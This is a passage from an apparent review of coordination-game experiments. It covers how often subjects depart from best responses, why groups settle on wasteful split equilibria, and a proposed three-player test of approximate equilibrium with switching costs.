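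With a majority of eight and a minority of seven, a minority member gets 30 points if the groups split and 32 if everybody links up and chooses the majority's favourite. With a majority of 12 and a minority of three, these payoffs are 14 and 32. A single minority member could double her payoff to 28 by linking to all 12 majority members and choosing their option, but all 12 would have to accept, so she cannot make this gain alone. Minority members proposed an average of 1.22 links to the majority per round, of which only 0.14 formed. The evidence is thin, since just nine of the 120 subjects were ever in a minority of three.

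### How often people depart from a best response

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, tested the two-group language game on a complete network. They ran 12 sessions with 20 subjects each, 240 in all, over 200 rounds. In one version, each of the 11 members of group A who chose option a earned 0.57 times the share of other subjects who also chose a, and those who chose b earned 0.43 times the share of others who chose b. For the nine members of group B, the weights were 0.33 for a and 0.67 for b. Before each round, subjects learned only their own payoff and the number of people who chose each option in the previous round.

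Subjects chose a best response to the previous round more than 92% of the time. The other 7.6% of choices became rarer as the session went on, but they were not purely random. A subject who had just departed from her best response did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for other subjects. Departures were also more common among people who disliked the prevailing option. When option a was the best response for everyone in the version above, group B departed from it 21% of the time and group A 2%. Some subjects said afterwards that they had been signalling their unhappiness.

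These departures were enough to disrupt exact equilibria. In every session, the subjects settled at an equilibrium and later left it, and they moved from near one equilibrium to near another between 5 and 27 times. An exact equilibrium may therefore not last when a few determined people are willing to lose money for a while.

A group A member who chose a while everyone else chose b got 0 instead of 0.43, so switching back to b would have improved her payoff by an infinite factor. But Lim and Neary paid for only two of the 200 rounds, so her expected loss was only about five US cents. We can infer little about behaviour from a ratio when the stakes are this low.

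Approximate equilibrium assumes that people ignore gains below some percentage. If they did, departures from the best response should depend on the ratio between the payoffs from the two options. Lim and Neary found instead that departures depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the alternative. This is evidence against a fixed percentage threshold, though not strong evidence, because the two payoffs change together within a group. Each extra person on one option raises its payoff and lowers the other's by fixed amounts, so only comparisons between groups, options and versions of the game can separate their effects.

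Kearns and colleagues simulated a looser rule, in which a player chooses each colour with a probability proportional to its score, which is its payment multiplied by the share of her neighbours using it. When one colour scores 1.618 times as high as the other, a player following this rule still chooses the lower-scoring colour 38% of the time. The simulated and real times to agreement had a correlation of 0.60. The rule therefore describes group behaviour fairly well, but the correlation does not show that any individual followed it.

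### Gains from switching at the split outcomes

In a split outcome, each group chooses its own favourite. The table gives the factor by which a player's payoff would change if she switched from that outcome, and the last column compares welfare in the split with the optimum. All figures are calculated from the published payoffs.

| Split outcome | She switches alone | Her whole group switches | Share of optimum |
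|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, 8 and 7 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 66% |
| Ellwardt and colleagues, 8 and 7 | below 1 | 1.07 | 67% |
| Ellwardt and colleagues, 12 and 3 | below 1 | 2.29 | 76% |
| Lim and Neary, 11 and 9 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 54% |

The figures are for the player or group that would do best by switching. In the rows for Ellwardt and colleagues, a player who switches alone keeps her links, while a group that switches also forms links with the other side.

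A player who switched alone would lose in every case, so all four outcomes are exact equilibria. Nobody had to pass up a gain of 41% or 62% to keep them in place, so the experiments don't test whether people would tolerate the factors of 1.414 and 1.618. The experiments do show that groups can settle on an exact equilibrium that wastes a third of the welfare, even when they could all do better together.

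In a group split eight to seven, if the whole minority had switched to the majority's preferred choice, each minority member would have gained only 7%, while each majority member's payoff would have nearly doubled. The majority had no way to share its gain with the minority, and a minority member who switched too early would have been worse off.

### What the designs leave untested

Two-option matching games always have a pure equilibrium, so these experiments can show people coordinating badly, but not what people do when no pure equilibrium exists. Studying that would require a game like the ring of three, which no experiment seems to have used.

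An experiment would be easy to run with three subjects. Each could earn 14 points for choosing her favourite option, 10 for her second and nothing for her third, plus 10 for matching the next player. If all three start on the same option, the subject who ranks it third earns 10 points and could earn 14 by switching to her favourite. An experimenter could see whether she switches, and then vary the gain to find out how large it must be before she does.

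Such a test would also need a switching cost, because switching costs are one of the main reasons to expect an approximate equilibrium to last, and subjects in the existing experiments could change their choices for free. The groups should change from round to round, as Ellwardt and colleagues arranged. In a fixed group, a subject might pass up a gain because she expects the others to join her in choosing her favourite option next time, rather than because she considers the gain too small.
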